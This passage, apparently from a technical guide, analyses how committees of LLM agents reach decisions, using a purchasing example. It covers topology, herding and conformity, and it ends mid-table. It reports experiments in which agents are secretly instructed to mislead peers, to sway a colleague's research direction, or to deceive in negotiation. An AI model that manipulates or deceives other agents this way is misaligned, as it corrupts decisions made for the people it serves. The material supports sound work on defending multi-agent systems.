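In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck can spread before the members' leaning has much effect, but in a large group the early luck averages out and the leaning determines the outcome. Simple voting shows the same pattern. If each member has a 52.5% chance of voting for Alder, Alder has the majority in 55% of first votes among five members, 69% among 101 and 94% among 1,001. A larger group is more likely to choose the option its members favour, whether or not that option is correct.

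The size at which the outcome became fully predictable ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her" over "his", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", even though single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences. The main patterns held when Flint and colleagues changed the temperature, the length of memory and the points. When agents also gave brief reasons, groups still developed biases that grew with size, but it is unclear whether reversals occur in that version too.

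The naming game rewards agreement and has no right answer, so it resembles a committee prompted to reach consensus more than one whose members check a calculation. The findings on very large groups matter little for a committee of five, but the change between three and ten agents is directly relevant.

Agreement can also become harder as groups grow. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that agents' tendency to follow the majority weakened in larger groups, until they could no longer agree in practice. More capable models could coordinate in larger groups. Agents in those experiments had information about the whole group, while agents in the naming game met one partner at a time.

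Okawa's full equation suggests the opposite, because each additional peer adds the same amount of pull. If each peer contributes 0.2 to J and b is 1, a member with four peers has J = 0.8, below the threshold, and a member with nine peers has J = 1.8, above it. The calculation fails if members pay less attention to each peer when the list is longer, which the 2024 result suggests they do. A developer cannot safely predict how a committee of ten will behave from tests of a committee of five.

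### Choosing the settings

The number of rounds should depend on how much the members still have to tell one another. In the worked example, going from two updates to eight changed the split from 56–44 to 92–8 without any new evidence. One exchange of facts and one revision is a sensible starting point, and further rounds are justified by something specific, such as a disputed calculation or an unanswered question. A low limit on rounds is not enough protection by itself, since Okawa's groups sometimes agreed within a round or two.

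Stopping as soon as everyone agrees can produce a misleading consensus even without conformity. If five members each pick one of two suppliers at random in every round, they will be unanimous in 1 round out of 16 on average. A program that allows ten rounds and stops at the first unanimous one will then report a unanimous verdict in 48% of runs. It is better to stop after a fixed number of rounds, or when a round has produced no new fact or correction, and to report the first split of votes alongside the last.

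Repeating the whole discussion from the start is often more informative than extending it. If five runs with fresh contexts end in near-unanimous verdicts for different suppliers, chance probably decided them. If all five favour the same supplier, the reason may be good evidence or a bias the members share. The developer still has to check the verdict against the members' private answers and against cases with known answers.

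Some randomness helps in those private answers. Copies of one model at a temperature near zero will mostly repeat one another, which hides how unsure the model is. The coffee-machine maker could try two or three temperatures on past purchasing decisions and keep the one that gives the most accurate verdicts, even if another gives more agreement.

The company should run those tests with the planned number of members, and with a few more and a few fewer. If five members choose correctly as often as nine, the smaller committee is cheaper and easier to check.

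## Deciding which members hear which

If every member of a five-member committee reads every other member's answer, the controlling program copies twenty answers into prompts in each round. With nine members it copies seventy-two. A developer can reduce this number by connecting fewer pairs of members. In a star, one central member (the hub) exchanges messages with all the others, who do not hear one another. In a ring, each member hears two neighbours, and in a chain, each member hears only the one before it. The pattern of connections, or topology, also affects how much each member's opinion influences the final answer, even if no member has a special role or the authority to decide.

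### How connections become influence

The standard model of this effect comes from Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Each member holds a number, such as an estimate of the yearly cost of buying from Alder. In every round it replaces that number with a weighted average of its own estimate and the ones it hears:

bᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t).

Here bⱼ is member j's estimate and Wᵢⱼ is the weight that member i gives it. The weights each member gives add up to 1. If every member's estimate can influence every other member's, directly or through others, and at least one member gives some weight to its own estimate, all the estimates converge on a weighted average of the initial ones. A member's weight in this average is high if other members give its estimate a lot of weight, and higher still if those members also have a lot of weight in the average.

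Suppose each member keeps half of its own opinion and takes the other half from the average of its neighbours. In a five-member star, the four outer members each give the hub a weight of one half. The hub's final weight v is therefore half of its own final weight plus half of everyone else's:

v = v/2 + (1 − v)/2, so v = 1/2.

The outer members share the other half, with one eighth each. In a ring, all five members are in the same position, so each has one fifth.

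Suppose the true cost is €100,000 and one member wrongly says €130,000, while the others are right. The star settles at €115,000 if the hub made the mistake and €103,750 if an outer member did. The ring settles at €106,000 whoever made it. Compared with the ring, the star therefore reduces the effect of an outer member's mistake but increases the effect of the hub's.

If the members' errors are unrelated and of similar size, the effective number of members is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. This is 1/(1/4 + 4/64) = 3.2 for the star and 5 for the ring. Adding members to the star barely helps, because the hub always keeps half the weight. With n members the effective number is 4(n − 1)/n, which is always below 4. It is 3.6 for ten members and 3.96 for a hundred.

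In 2010, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson worked out the general condition for a large group to converge to the truth. According to the summary in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it does so if and only if no single member stays too influential as the group grows. A ring meets this condition because each member's weight is 1/n, but a star does not.

A chain does slightly worse than a star if the message passes along it once and the last member's opinion is the verdict. With the same half-and-half averaging, the last of five members has a weight of 1/2, the fourth 1/4, the third 1/8, and the first two 1/16 each. The effective number is 2.98, and it stays below 3 however long the chain is.

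Unequal weights are an advantage if the member with the most weight is sufficiently more accurate than the others. In the five-member example, the star gives a more accurate estimate than the ring only if the hub's typical error is less than about 68% of the others'.

### Which predictions hold for language models

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues tested DeGroot's model on groups of 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents discussed topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The researchers prompted some agents to rely 80% on their own previous opinion and others 60%, and used a separate model to score each message from "against" to "for".

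The groups usually converged, but DeGroot's model predicted their final opinion poorly. It was right 32% of the time when the options were for, neutral and against, compared with 33% for guessing, and 60% of the time when the options were only for and against. Groups tended to move against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, sometimes even when a large majority started on the other side. DeGroot's model cannot produce this drift because it averages members' opinions and includes no bias that they all share. Giving members equal weight therefore does not protect a group from a bias in the language model they all run on.

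The model's forecast of speed was much better. It gives the number of rounds in which disagreement halves as

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|),

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of weights W. In effect, it is the factor by which the most persistent disagreement shrinks in each round. Yazici and colleagues found that the halving times of their groups closely followed this formula. The next table applies it to members that keep half of their own opinion.

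| Topology | Effective number, five members | Answers copied per round | Rounds to halve disagreement, five members | Rounds to halve disagreement, 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 3.2 | 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ring | 5 | 10 | 1.6 | 28 |
| Full connection | 5 | 20 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The difference between a ring and full connection is small for five members and very large for twenty. A developer can use the formula to estimate how many rounds a sparsely connected committee would need to reach agreement.

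Language models also depart from simple averaging because the number of messages affects them even when the share expressing a view stays the same. In DeGroot's model, hearing a view from 2 of 10 equally weighted contacts has the same effect as hearing it from 20 of 100. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked agents running on mistral:7b whether to share a social media post. An agent shared it at most 1% of the time when 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had done so. When 20 of 100 had done so, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post's content. Forecasts that ignored the number of contacts were inaccurate, and they were least accurate on networks where some agents had many more contacts than others.

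These agents were prompted to maximise engagement, so the percentages won't apply to a purchasing committee. But a star is just as uneven, because its hub reads several messages while each outer member reads one. Copies of one model may therefore respond to disagreement differently in the two positions, and a developer should test each position with the number of messages it will receive.

### When members use only part of what they receive

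DeGroot's model takes the weights as given. Liu and colleagues argue that language models use only part of what they receive and concentrate on the most prominent sources, so the list of who receives whose messages overstates how much information a group combines. Their model derives the weights from three quantities:

- Exposure, Wᵢⱼ, is the share of the messages reaching member i that come from member j. Old messages can count for less.
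- Social power, πⱼ, is member j's standing as a source. It is given by πⱼ = (1 − ζ)/n + ζ Σᵢ πᵢWᵢⱼ, so a member has more power if powerful members hear it often. The setting ζ lies between 0 and 1, and at 0 everyone has equal power.
- Attention width, β, controls how evenly a member spreads its attention over its sources.

The influence of member j on member i is then

Cᵢⱼ = (Wᵢⱼπⱼ)^(1/β) / Σₖ (Wᵢₖπₖ)^(1/β).

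Suppose a member hears four others equally often, and one of them has twice the social power of each of the other three. Its attention divides up like this:

| Attention width β | Most powerful source | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 77.1% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 23.5% |
| 10 | 26.3% | 24.6% |

A modest difference in standing becomes near-total dominance when attention is narrow. If every other member attends almost entirely to the hub, and the hub attends almost entirely to one other member, those two each end up with about half the final weight. The effective number is then close to 2, however large the committee is, because the remaining members receive almost no attention. Liu and colleagues call this herding.

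They prove that the effective number cannot exceed 8, regardless of group size, once attention is narrow enough. This guarantee of herding requires narrower attention when members have more sources, as they do in a large group with many connections. If the top source scores twice as high as any other, the proof requires β of at most 0.39 for members with four sources and 0.18 for members with 23.

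Wide attention removes the dominance of powerful sources, but members still differ in how many connections they have. If connections run both ways and member i has dᵢ of them, the effective number approaches (Σdᵢ)²/Σdᵢ². This limit equals n only if all members have the same number of connections. For a star, it is again 4(n − 1)/n, because the outer members can listen only to the central member and widening their attention changes nothing.

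### Spreading attention more evenly

Liu and colleagues propose a rule that limits the total attention any member can receive. Each member has a divisor, which starts at 1. To calculate influence, the program divides each member's score by that member's divisor and rescales the results to add up to 1. After each round, it multiplies each member's divisor by the total attention that member received from everyone.

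Suppose the hub of a five-member committee receives a total attention of 3.2 in the first round and the others receive 0.45 each. Dividing each member's next-round score by its total cuts the hub's score to less than a third and more than doubles the others' scores. If the scores otherwise stay fixed and the connections allow it, repeating these adjustments brings everyone's total to 1. In the simplified model, all first estimates then have equal weight, and the effective number is n.

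In a star network, the remedy is for the outer members to listen to the hub less. The hub can receive a total of at most 1 in attention, so the four outer members can give it at most a quarter of their attention on average and must keep the rest for their own opinions. If the developer wants outer members to learn from one another, connecting them directly makes more sense.

Equal weights are also the wrong target when some members are more accurate than others. Liu and colleagues describe a version that gives each member a weight inversely proportional to the variance of its errors, but the developer has to know those variances. The theorems about accuracy assume independent errors, so the rule does not correct mistakes that members share.

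### What the experiments with language models add

These proofs concern members that average numbers by formula. To test whether language models behave similarly, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 agents separate numerical estimates. The groups' answers tracked the theoretical predictions fairly well (slope 0.88, R² 0.74).

They also report that the gap between the agents and the simplified model stayed below a theoretical ceiling in all 254 cases, but this is not further evidence. The ceiling depends on the agents' largest deviation from the formula in the same run, so the gap cannot mathematically exceed it.

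Another set of experiments used HiddenBench problems and the game Werewolf. In HiddenBench, 24 agents held different clues, and in Werewolf, 16 agents discussed which of them was secretly an adversary. All agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B. A confidently wrong agent held the most influential position in HiddenBench, and the werewolf held it in Werewolf. Moving from narrow to wide attention raised accuracy by 64 percentage points on HiddenBench and 61 in Werewolf. The collapse also disappeared when the experimenters removed the misleading agent.

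The program set the attention width in these experiments by choosing which messages to show. Each agent saw messages only from the smallest set of peers that made up 90% of its calculated attention. In the example above, that would be only the most powerful source at β = 0.1 and all four sources at β = 3. The experiments therefore show what happens when a program passes on only the most prominent messages and the most prominent member is wrong, not how narrowly a language model attends to a prompt that contains every message.

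In a numerical test with Qwen2.5-3B, narrow attention produced an error of about 42 when social power affected the selection of messages and 5.5 when it did not. With wide attention, the error was about 4 to 6 in both cases. If a developer has room for only two messages in a prompt, choosing them at random or in rotation is probably safer than choosing messages from the members whom everyone else already hears.

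The pricing rule helped when the program applied it once per round. Accuracy on HiddenBench rose from 10% to 61% over the discussion. In Werewolf, accuracy rose only from 5% to 18%, compared with 24% when the program fully adjusted the prices every round.

### Central and distributed groups

Those experiments deliberately placed a misleading agent at the centre. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of seven agents, none of them set up to mislead, on whether 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true. In the star and in a three-level hierarchy, the agent at the top decided after one exchange. In the ring and the fully connected group, agents exchanged judgments for up to ten rounds.

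In most runs a fixed formula, rather than the models, combined the agents' judgments and stated confidence. The runs without the formula, in which agents relied on the text of the messages, are closer to an ordinary committee:

| Arrangement | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Average rounds to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 64% | 70% | 67% | none |
| Star | 69% | 71% | 70% | one exchange |
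| Hierarchy | 68% | 70% | 71% | one exchange |
| Ring | 69% | 71% | 70% | 6.7 to 7.4 |
| Full connection | 74% | 76% | 75% | 5.0 to 5.4 |

Full connection did best with all three models and needed fewer rounds than the ring. Its lead of about five points is only suggestive, because Han and colleagues say their standard errors were below nine points but don't give exact values. The star matched the ring after a single exchange, so the ring's extra rounds brought no visible benefit here.

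With the formula and a self-weight setting of 0.75, the star reached 80% to 82%, the ring 75% to 79% and full connection 78% to 85%. But the topology also changes how much weight agents give themselves, because the formula adds up the neighbours' weights instead of averaging them. If everyone is equally confident, an agent at that setting keeps 60% of the weight with two neighbours and a third with six. The better results of dense groups could come partly from agents relying less on themselves.

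The choice of model for the hub mattered in these experiments, as the weights of a star would suggest. A GPT-4o hub with GPT-3.5 agents in one of its two branches reached 82%, while a GPT-3.5 hub with GPT-4o agents in one branch reached 77%. Hubs also agreed more often with agents built on their own model. Han and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward those agents, but errors shared by copies of the same model could produce the same pattern.

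Liu and colleagues found a similar advantage in a task where agents had to choose colours that differed from their neighbours'. Placing the stronger models at the centre instead of the edge avoided 1.5 conflicts in groups of eight and 10.6 in groups of fifty.

GPT-4o groups with more connections and less self-reliance also reached wrong verdicts with high confidence more often. A fully connected committee's confidence is therefore a poor reason to skip checking its answer.

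### Five topologies with a corrupted answer

*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) studied how far a single bad answer spreads. Groups of five agents predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a patient would return to hospital. The experimenters replaced the answers of chosen agents with ones based only on the person's gender, then counted how many later decisions changed. They tested Qwen and Gemma models in a star, a chain, a fully connected group, a mesh (each agent heard three others) and a cycle (a chain that returns to its first agent for the final decision).

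In the fully connected group and the mesh, replacing one to three answers had little effect. With four of the five replaced, Qwen3-8B agents changed about 12% of later decisions in the fully connected group and 10% in the mesh. In the star, replacing only the hub's answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions and 22% of the hub's own later ones. Replacing the answers of one to three outer agents had almost no effect.

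Chains were vulnerable at every position, and generally more so near the end. With Gemma-4-26B-A4B, replacing the first agent's answer changed 17% of later decisions, and replacing the fourth agent's answer changed 30%. But agents using this model mostly moved away from the inserted answer. A chain can therefore be unstable even if its members reject what they read, which simple averaging would not predict.

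The topologies also differed in how the group decided and in what order agents spoke. The fully connected group and the mesh took a majority vote, while one agent decided in the star, chain and cycle. The vote cannot explain the percentages above, which are based on individual agents' decisions, but the speaking order might. Agents in the fully connected group and the mesh answered privately before reading anything. In the star the hub spoke first, and in the chain only the first agent answered without seeing another's decision.

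The cycle offers some evidence that an earlier private answer helps. Its first agent answered alone and later made the final decision. That decision changed less than the last agent's decision in the chain, whichever position the replaced answer was in. A chain or star that collected private answers first might therefore be less affected by a replaced answer than the ones in this experiment.

### Large networks with stubborn members

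A member can also repeat the same answer throughout, rather than give a corrupted answer once. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied such members in the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to choose the same word. They simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents using the word choices that Flint and colleagues had recorded for four models.

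After a group had settled on one word, the experimenters replaced some agents with ones that always chose the other word. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, the median share of replacements needed to overturn the agreement was 3% if they were at the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest connections. Position mattered less on a network with more even connections, where the shares were 6%, 13% and 15%.

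For three of the four models, groups agreed fastest when every agent was connected to every other, and slowest when each agent had four neighbours. Groups that agreed slowly were not consistently harder to overturn. With Phi-4, randomly placed stubborn agents had to make up 29% of a fully connected group to displace the word it favoured, but only 13% of a four-neighbour group. With Llama, they had to make up 24% of the fully connected group and 31% of the four-neighbour group.

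Topology rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. The exact shares in such large groups are of little use for a committee of five, but the effect of position is more likely to carry over, because it also appears in DeGroot's model and in the experiment with corrupted answers.

### Choosing a topology

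A star makes sense if one member is known to be clearly more accurate than the rest, or if the budget allows only a few messages. The most accurate model should be the hub, and the outer members should answer before they hear from it. If no member stands out, a vote among private answers uses fewer messages than a star and does not give one member half the weight.

A chain suits work that comes in stages but has few advantages for a single question that all members can judge. In staged work, one agent might extract prices from the quotations, the next calculate the full cost and a third check the contract. Each agent should receive the original documents along with its predecessor's answer, so that details such as the freight charge do not get lost.

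A ring gives members equal weight and keeps prompts short. It also gives members with a minority view more time to win support before the group agrees. But a ring is a poor choice when members hold different facts, because a fact held by one member needs two rounds to reach everyone in a ring of five and ten in a ring of twenty, and every member on the way has to pass it on.

For a committee of about five, full connection, where every member hears every other, is the best-supported arrangement. Everyone can read a fact in its original wording, and no member gains influence from its position in the network. The main danger is that members quickly agree on an error many of them share, so private first answers and a low limit on rounds matter more than they do in a ring.

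Larger groups can keep most of these benefits without connecting every member to every other, if all members have the same number of neighbours. Passaro and colleagues found that groups of 10,000 agents based on QwQ-32B, with 16 neighbours each, took at most 1.8 times as long to reach agreement as fully connected groups.

A committee can also use one network for facts and another for opinions. The coffee-machine maker could post the freight note and the delivery record where all five members can read them, but let each member read the recommendations of only two others. Every member would then have the evidence against Alder in the first round, and an early majority for Alder would take longer to spread.

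## Limiting the influence of a single member

Even when every member hears every other, so that none has a better position, one member can decide the outcome through what it writes. Suppose one member of the purchasing committee misses the freight note and argues for Alder in three confident paragraphs. It presents itself as an expert on costs and restates its conclusion in every round, while the delivery member reports the late shipments in a single line. The other three may well follow the longer message, although its author has no authority over them.

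A member can pull the others towards its estimate simply by never revising it. In the earlier example of DeGroot's averaging, one member put the yearly cost of buying from Alder at €130,000 instead of €100,000, and a ring of five settled at €106,000. Five fully connected members would settle there too if they all revised. If the mistaken member never revises and the others each give its estimate a weight of one eighth, they move an eighth of the remaining distance towards it in each round. They reach about €107,000 after two rounds, €114,600 after five and €122,100 after ten, and keep approaching €130,000.

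### When a member deserves its influence

Sometimes a committee should follow one member. Suppose one member is right 90% of the time about which of two suppliers is better, the other four are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. With one vote each, the majority is right 89.0% of the time, slightly less often than the best member alone. If each supplier is equally likely to be the better one, the most accurate rule is to follow the best member unless all four others disagree. That rule is right 91.7% of the time. If the other four were each right only 60% of the time, the most accurate rule would be to follow the best member even when all four disagreed.

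A member deserves its influence to the extent that it is right more often than the others. It has captured the committee if it would sway the others about as much when it was wrong. A member may write more when it has found more evidence, so length and confidence are not bad signs in themselves, but it can also write a long and confident message with no evidence.

In most experiments on persuasion between agents, the persuaders argue for wrong answers or for positions with no right answer. These experiments don't test whether a model accepts correct arguments, so a model that ignored its peers completely would look ideal.

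### One deciding agent and five peers

Ko and colleagues tested how far peers can mislead an agent that makes the final decision. In each trial, five peers answered a question and gave their reasons. The deciding agent read all five opinions in random order before answering. Between zero and five of the peers had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer, while the others tried to solve the problem.

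The questions came from three benchmarks. BBQ has questions about short scenes that invite a stereotype. The scene leaves out the answer in the ambiguous version and includes it in the other. MMLU-Pro has difficult academic questions with ten options. MetaTool has questions about whether a task needs a software tool, and which of ten tools fits it. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all of which are old by late 2026.

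With five honest peers, the deciding agent usually did as well as it did alone, or slightly better. Most models withstood one or two wrong peers, but their accuracy collapsed once three of the five were wrong. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10% when all five were wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, lost accuracy steadily from the first wrong peer. A reasoning model in the deciding role was similarly vulnerable.

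The sharp fall in accuracy at three wrong peers suggests that the deciding agents mostly followed the majority. A vote among the peers would fail at the same point, because three wrong peers who agree outvote two right ones. This part of the experiment therefore shows conformity more than capture by one member. Evidence in the question gave some protection. When the question contained the answer, accuracy began to fall with the first wrong peer, but it fell less steeply than on ambiguous BBQ questions, where it held up against one or two wrong peers and then fell quickly.

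Ko and colleagues then ran the wrong peers on a different model from the deciding agent. Qwen2.5-7B did worse against three wrong peers running on Qwen2.5-14B than against three copies of itself, and Qwen2.5-14B did better when the wrong peers ran on the smaller model. GPT-4o peers were also more misleading than GPT-4o mini peers. Yet on several tasks Qwen2.5-14B misled the Qwen agents more than GPT-4o did, which may mean that arguments in a familiar style are more persuasive. Ko and colleagues call the effect of ability "perceived expertise", but the deciding agent could judge expertise only from the quality of the messages. The simplest explanation is that more capable models write better arguments for wrong answers.

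The test of argument length comes closest to the case of a single dominant member, because only one of the five peers was wrong. That peer's argument ranged from one sentence to three paragraphs, and longer versions lowered accuracy on most tasks. On BBQ, Qwen2.5-7B lost 3 to 4 percentage points in every category. Qwen2.5-14B lost about 10 points when the scene contained the answer and very little when it did not. These losses are substantial for one peer, but accuracy fell far more when the majority was wrong.

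In the last test, three wrong peers appealed to their own credibility, to logic or to emotion. None of these styles made Qwen2.5-7B less accurate than it was against three opponents with neutral arguments. Appeals to credibility and logic lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in all four groups of MMLU-Pro subjects. All three styles lowered its accuracy by up to 7 points on ambiguous BBQ questions but had no effect when the scene contained the answer.

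These experiments measure how much harm a wrong advocate can do, but not how often one would appear without instructions. In an ordinary committee, a member argues for a wrong answer because it has made a mistake, and it might change its answer when another member points the mistake out. The scripted opponents had no chance to change theirs, because the exchange ended after one message from each peer.

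### One capable agent against two weaker ones

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, compared the effects of agents' numbers and ability. (This Choi is not the co-author of *Debate or Vote*.) They ran more than 2,500 debates on basic income, immigration, the death penalty, elite education and equal pay. Agents from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families argued for or against a proposal. After each of three turns, a neutral GPT-4o agent chose the most persuasive speaker.

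The neutral agent leaned towards one side on some topics, so the researchers ran each contest in two versions, with the sides swapped. The table gives simple averages of the two.

| Contest | Winning side | Share of turns it won |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents against one, same model | The two agents | 64% |
| One larger model against one smaller | The larger model | 67% |
| Two larger models against one smaller | The two larger models | 79% |
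| One larger model against two smaller | The larger model | 62% |

A single agent on a larger model beat two agents on smaller models more often than not, and adding the second opponent reduced its share of turns by only five percentage points. It did not win by writing very long messages, because the program limited each one to 256 tokens.

It is unclear whether the larger models deserved this influence, since the questions have no right answers and the larger models may have made better arguments. The neutral agent also differed from a committee member, because its task was to pick the most persuasive speaker and it did not have to give up an answer of its own.

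### Why longer messages persuade

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects persuasion, using seven models, some with reasoning switched both on and off. One model answered a general-knowledge question correctly, and another then argued for a particular wrong answer. The persuasion rate was the share of cases in which the first model adopted that answer.

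Persuaders succeeded 21 percentage points more often on average when they sent their reasoning along with their argument. Reasoning they did not send had no consistent effect. It lowered the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 8.7 points and raised that of Hunyuan-7B by 1.7. Targets were also harder to mislead when they reasoned. Their own reasoning reduced the persuasion rate by 3.4 points when persuaders sent only arguments, and by 10.4 points when persuaders sent their reasoning too.

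To find out why visible reasoning was so persuasive, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with padding, random tokens or a repeated conclusion, each as long as the original reasoning.

| Text sent with the argument | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the question | 32.4% |

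Padding made a message more persuasive by about four fifths as much as real reasoning did, so most of the gain seems to come from length. Repeating the conclusion worked best, which suggests that a member can gain influence by restating its view within a single message as well as over several rounds. But content also mattered, since adding reasoning from another model, which could be flawed or contradict the argument, made the message less persuasive than giving no reasoning.

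More capable persuaders had little advantage in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, unlike the peers in those of Ko and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the questions. The exact rates depend on the positions of the options. The right answer was always option A and the persuader always argued for option D, and swapping the two changed the rates but preserved the differences between models.

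### Newer models in negotiation and research

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran each situation with and without an instruction to influence the other agent, and subtracted the average result without the instruction from the average result with it. The difference measures the instruction's effect across all runs, including those in which the agent refused or broke the rules. A separate estimate covers only runs in which the agent complied, but those runs are not a random sample.

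In one situation, two agents negotiated a meeting time, each on behalf of a different user. The persuader scored 1 for its preferred time, 0.5 for a time acceptable to both users, and 0 for an inconvenient time or no meeting. Without the instruction to persuade, nearly every negotiation ended in a compromise worth 0.5. The instruction raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.24 against Gemma 4-31B but lowered it by 0.41 against Sonnet 4.6. The next table shows why the effect differed, using the runs of all six persuaders.

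| Target | Accepted the persuader's preferred time | Offered a compromise | No meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-31B | 47% | 45% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 94% | 62% |

Gemma often conceded, while Sonnet almost never did. Sonnet usually offered a time that both users could accept, but the persuader tended to insist on its first choice, and many negotiations then ended without a meeting. The negative score for GPT-5.4 therefore reflects the persuader's refusal to compromise rather than concessions by Sonnet.

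But Sonnet 4.6 was easy to persuade in another experiment. In a simulated research project, two agents worked on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one, and shared a forum. One had a secret instruction to draw the other away from its assigned line of research, using only forum posts and without inventing facts. This instruction raised the share of runs in which the target substantially changed direction. The increase was 21 percentage points across all pairs of models, and 62 points when both agents ran on Sonnet 4.6.

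Smith and colleagues do not settle what generally causes such differences, but the situations give the target different reasons to resist. In the negotiation, the target had a user's interests to defend and could suggest a compromise, while a researcher often has good reason to follow a colleague's promising idea. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that resists persuasion in one task will resist it in another. In three other situations, where the persuader needed the other agent's approval, instructing it to persuade raised the average approval rate.

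A pilot for the research task also suggests that persistence makes persuasion more effective. With Sonnet 4.6 as the persuader and GPT-5.4 Mini as the target, the target changed direction in 20% of the 15 runs with eight working sessions and in 64% of the 207 runs with sixteen. The 20% figure is very uncertain because it comes from so few runs.

### Influence that other members pass on

A persuasive member can also affect the group through others that repeat its view. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studied networks of 18 to 42 agents in 4,400 runs, with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either one agent promoted a policy statement, or one argued for it and another argued against it. The other agents were not told to persuade anyone, but could post, comment and repost. After each of ten rounds, the researchers measured each agent's support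 for the statement on a scale from 0 to 1, using the probabilities the model gave to seven possible answers.

When two persuaders opposed each other, each extra message an agent read directly from one of them was associated with a small shift towards that persuader's side. Over a whole run, these shifts added up to between 0.16 and 0.32. Messages relayed by other agents usually had weaker associations. The shifts for relayed messages against the statement added up to between 0.015 and 0.053, and the association was statistically significant for all four models, compared with only two for relayed messages in favour. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a relayed message against the statement was associated with about as large a shift as a direct one.

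These are associations, because the researchers did not randomly assign who read which message. An agent's starting opinion also depended on its place in the network. With only one persuader, neither direct nor relayed messages were consistently associated with changes of opinion.

Relaying an argument can also weaken it. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-32B misled Hunyuan-7B in 54.2% of cases when it argued directly, but in only 19.6% when Llama-3-8B passed the argument on. But on questions of opinion, one chain through Llama-3-8B was slightly more persuasive than direct contact (65.5% against 63.9%).

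In a fully connected committee of five, everyone reads the dominant member's messages directly, so members who relay its claims mainly add repetition. If two members restate its claim that Alder is cheaper, another member sees the claim three times and may mistake it for three independent judgements.

### Length caps, equal turns, hidden identities and evidence

A cap on message length is the remedy with the most direct support. When Zhao and colleagues varied the maximum length of an argument, shorter arguments usually persuaded less, though not at every step. Ko and colleagues found the same on most tasks. But both sets of experiments used persuaders that were wrong, so they do not show how much a cap would weaken a member that was right. A tight cap could also cut facts the others need. The purchasing committee could, for example, limit each member's argument to a hundred words and let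 members post quotations from their files separately.

Equal turns would stop a member from gaining influence by posting more often. None of these experiments compared equal turns with unequal ones, but they suggest that equal turns are not enough. In Choi and colleagues' one-against-one debates, both sides had the same number of turns, and the larger model still won two thirds of the time. A stubborn member gains influence with every extra round, even if everyone speaks equally often. Limiting the number of rounds is therefore at least as important as giving members equal turns.

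Soffer and colleagues found that a claimed credential makes a wrong majority more influential, which is one reason to hide members' identities. Removing names and titles from the headings would not be enough, because a member can still call itself an expert in its message. The program would have to delete such claims as well. It could not hide a member's ability, which affects the quality of its arguments.

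Hiding identities also removes a good reason to listen to a member with a better record. A developer who knows from past questions that one member is more accurate can still give its answer more weight in the final decision without telling the other members whose answer it is.

Members could also send only evidence, with no recommendation or statement of confidence. In a small analysis of Qwen2.5-7B, Zhao and colleagues hid the words that stated the persuader's conclusion but left the reasoning in place, and the model no longer changed its answer. This is only weak evidence for this approach, because hiding the conclusion also hid the answer that the model was supposed to adopt.

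A bigger problem is that evidence can be false. When Smith and colleagues told agents to deceive in the scheduling task, Sonnet 4.6 accepted the persuader's preferred time in 53% of runs, compared with 1% when agents were told to persuade. A committee that exchanges only evidence therefore needs a way to check it, such as a reference to the document and line it came from. True evidence can also mislead if members post only the facts that support their own answers, as Mansuri and colleagues found in their hiring task.

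Developers can also make members harder to mislead. Zhao and colleagues tested a prompt that told models to check an argument's logic and evidence and to look for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims. With Llama-3-8B as the persuader, several models made fewer wrong changes to their answers, but the researchers warn that the prompt can also suppress useful changes. Letting members reason before they answer helps somewhat, but the reasoning model that Ko and colleagues tested was still swayed by peers that were wrong.

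The coffee-machine maker could start by keeping arguments short, allowing one revision and putting checkable facts in a separate place. It could then measure whether any member still has more influence than its accuracy justifies.

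## Turning opinions into a decision by vote, consensus or chair

Short arguments and a limit on revisions still leave a committee with several answers, which may not match. The decision rule turns them into one, and the choice of rule can change the verdict. Suppose the five members of the purchasing committee finish like this:

| Member | First answer | Final answer | Confidence in final answer |
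|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Birch | Alder | 60% |
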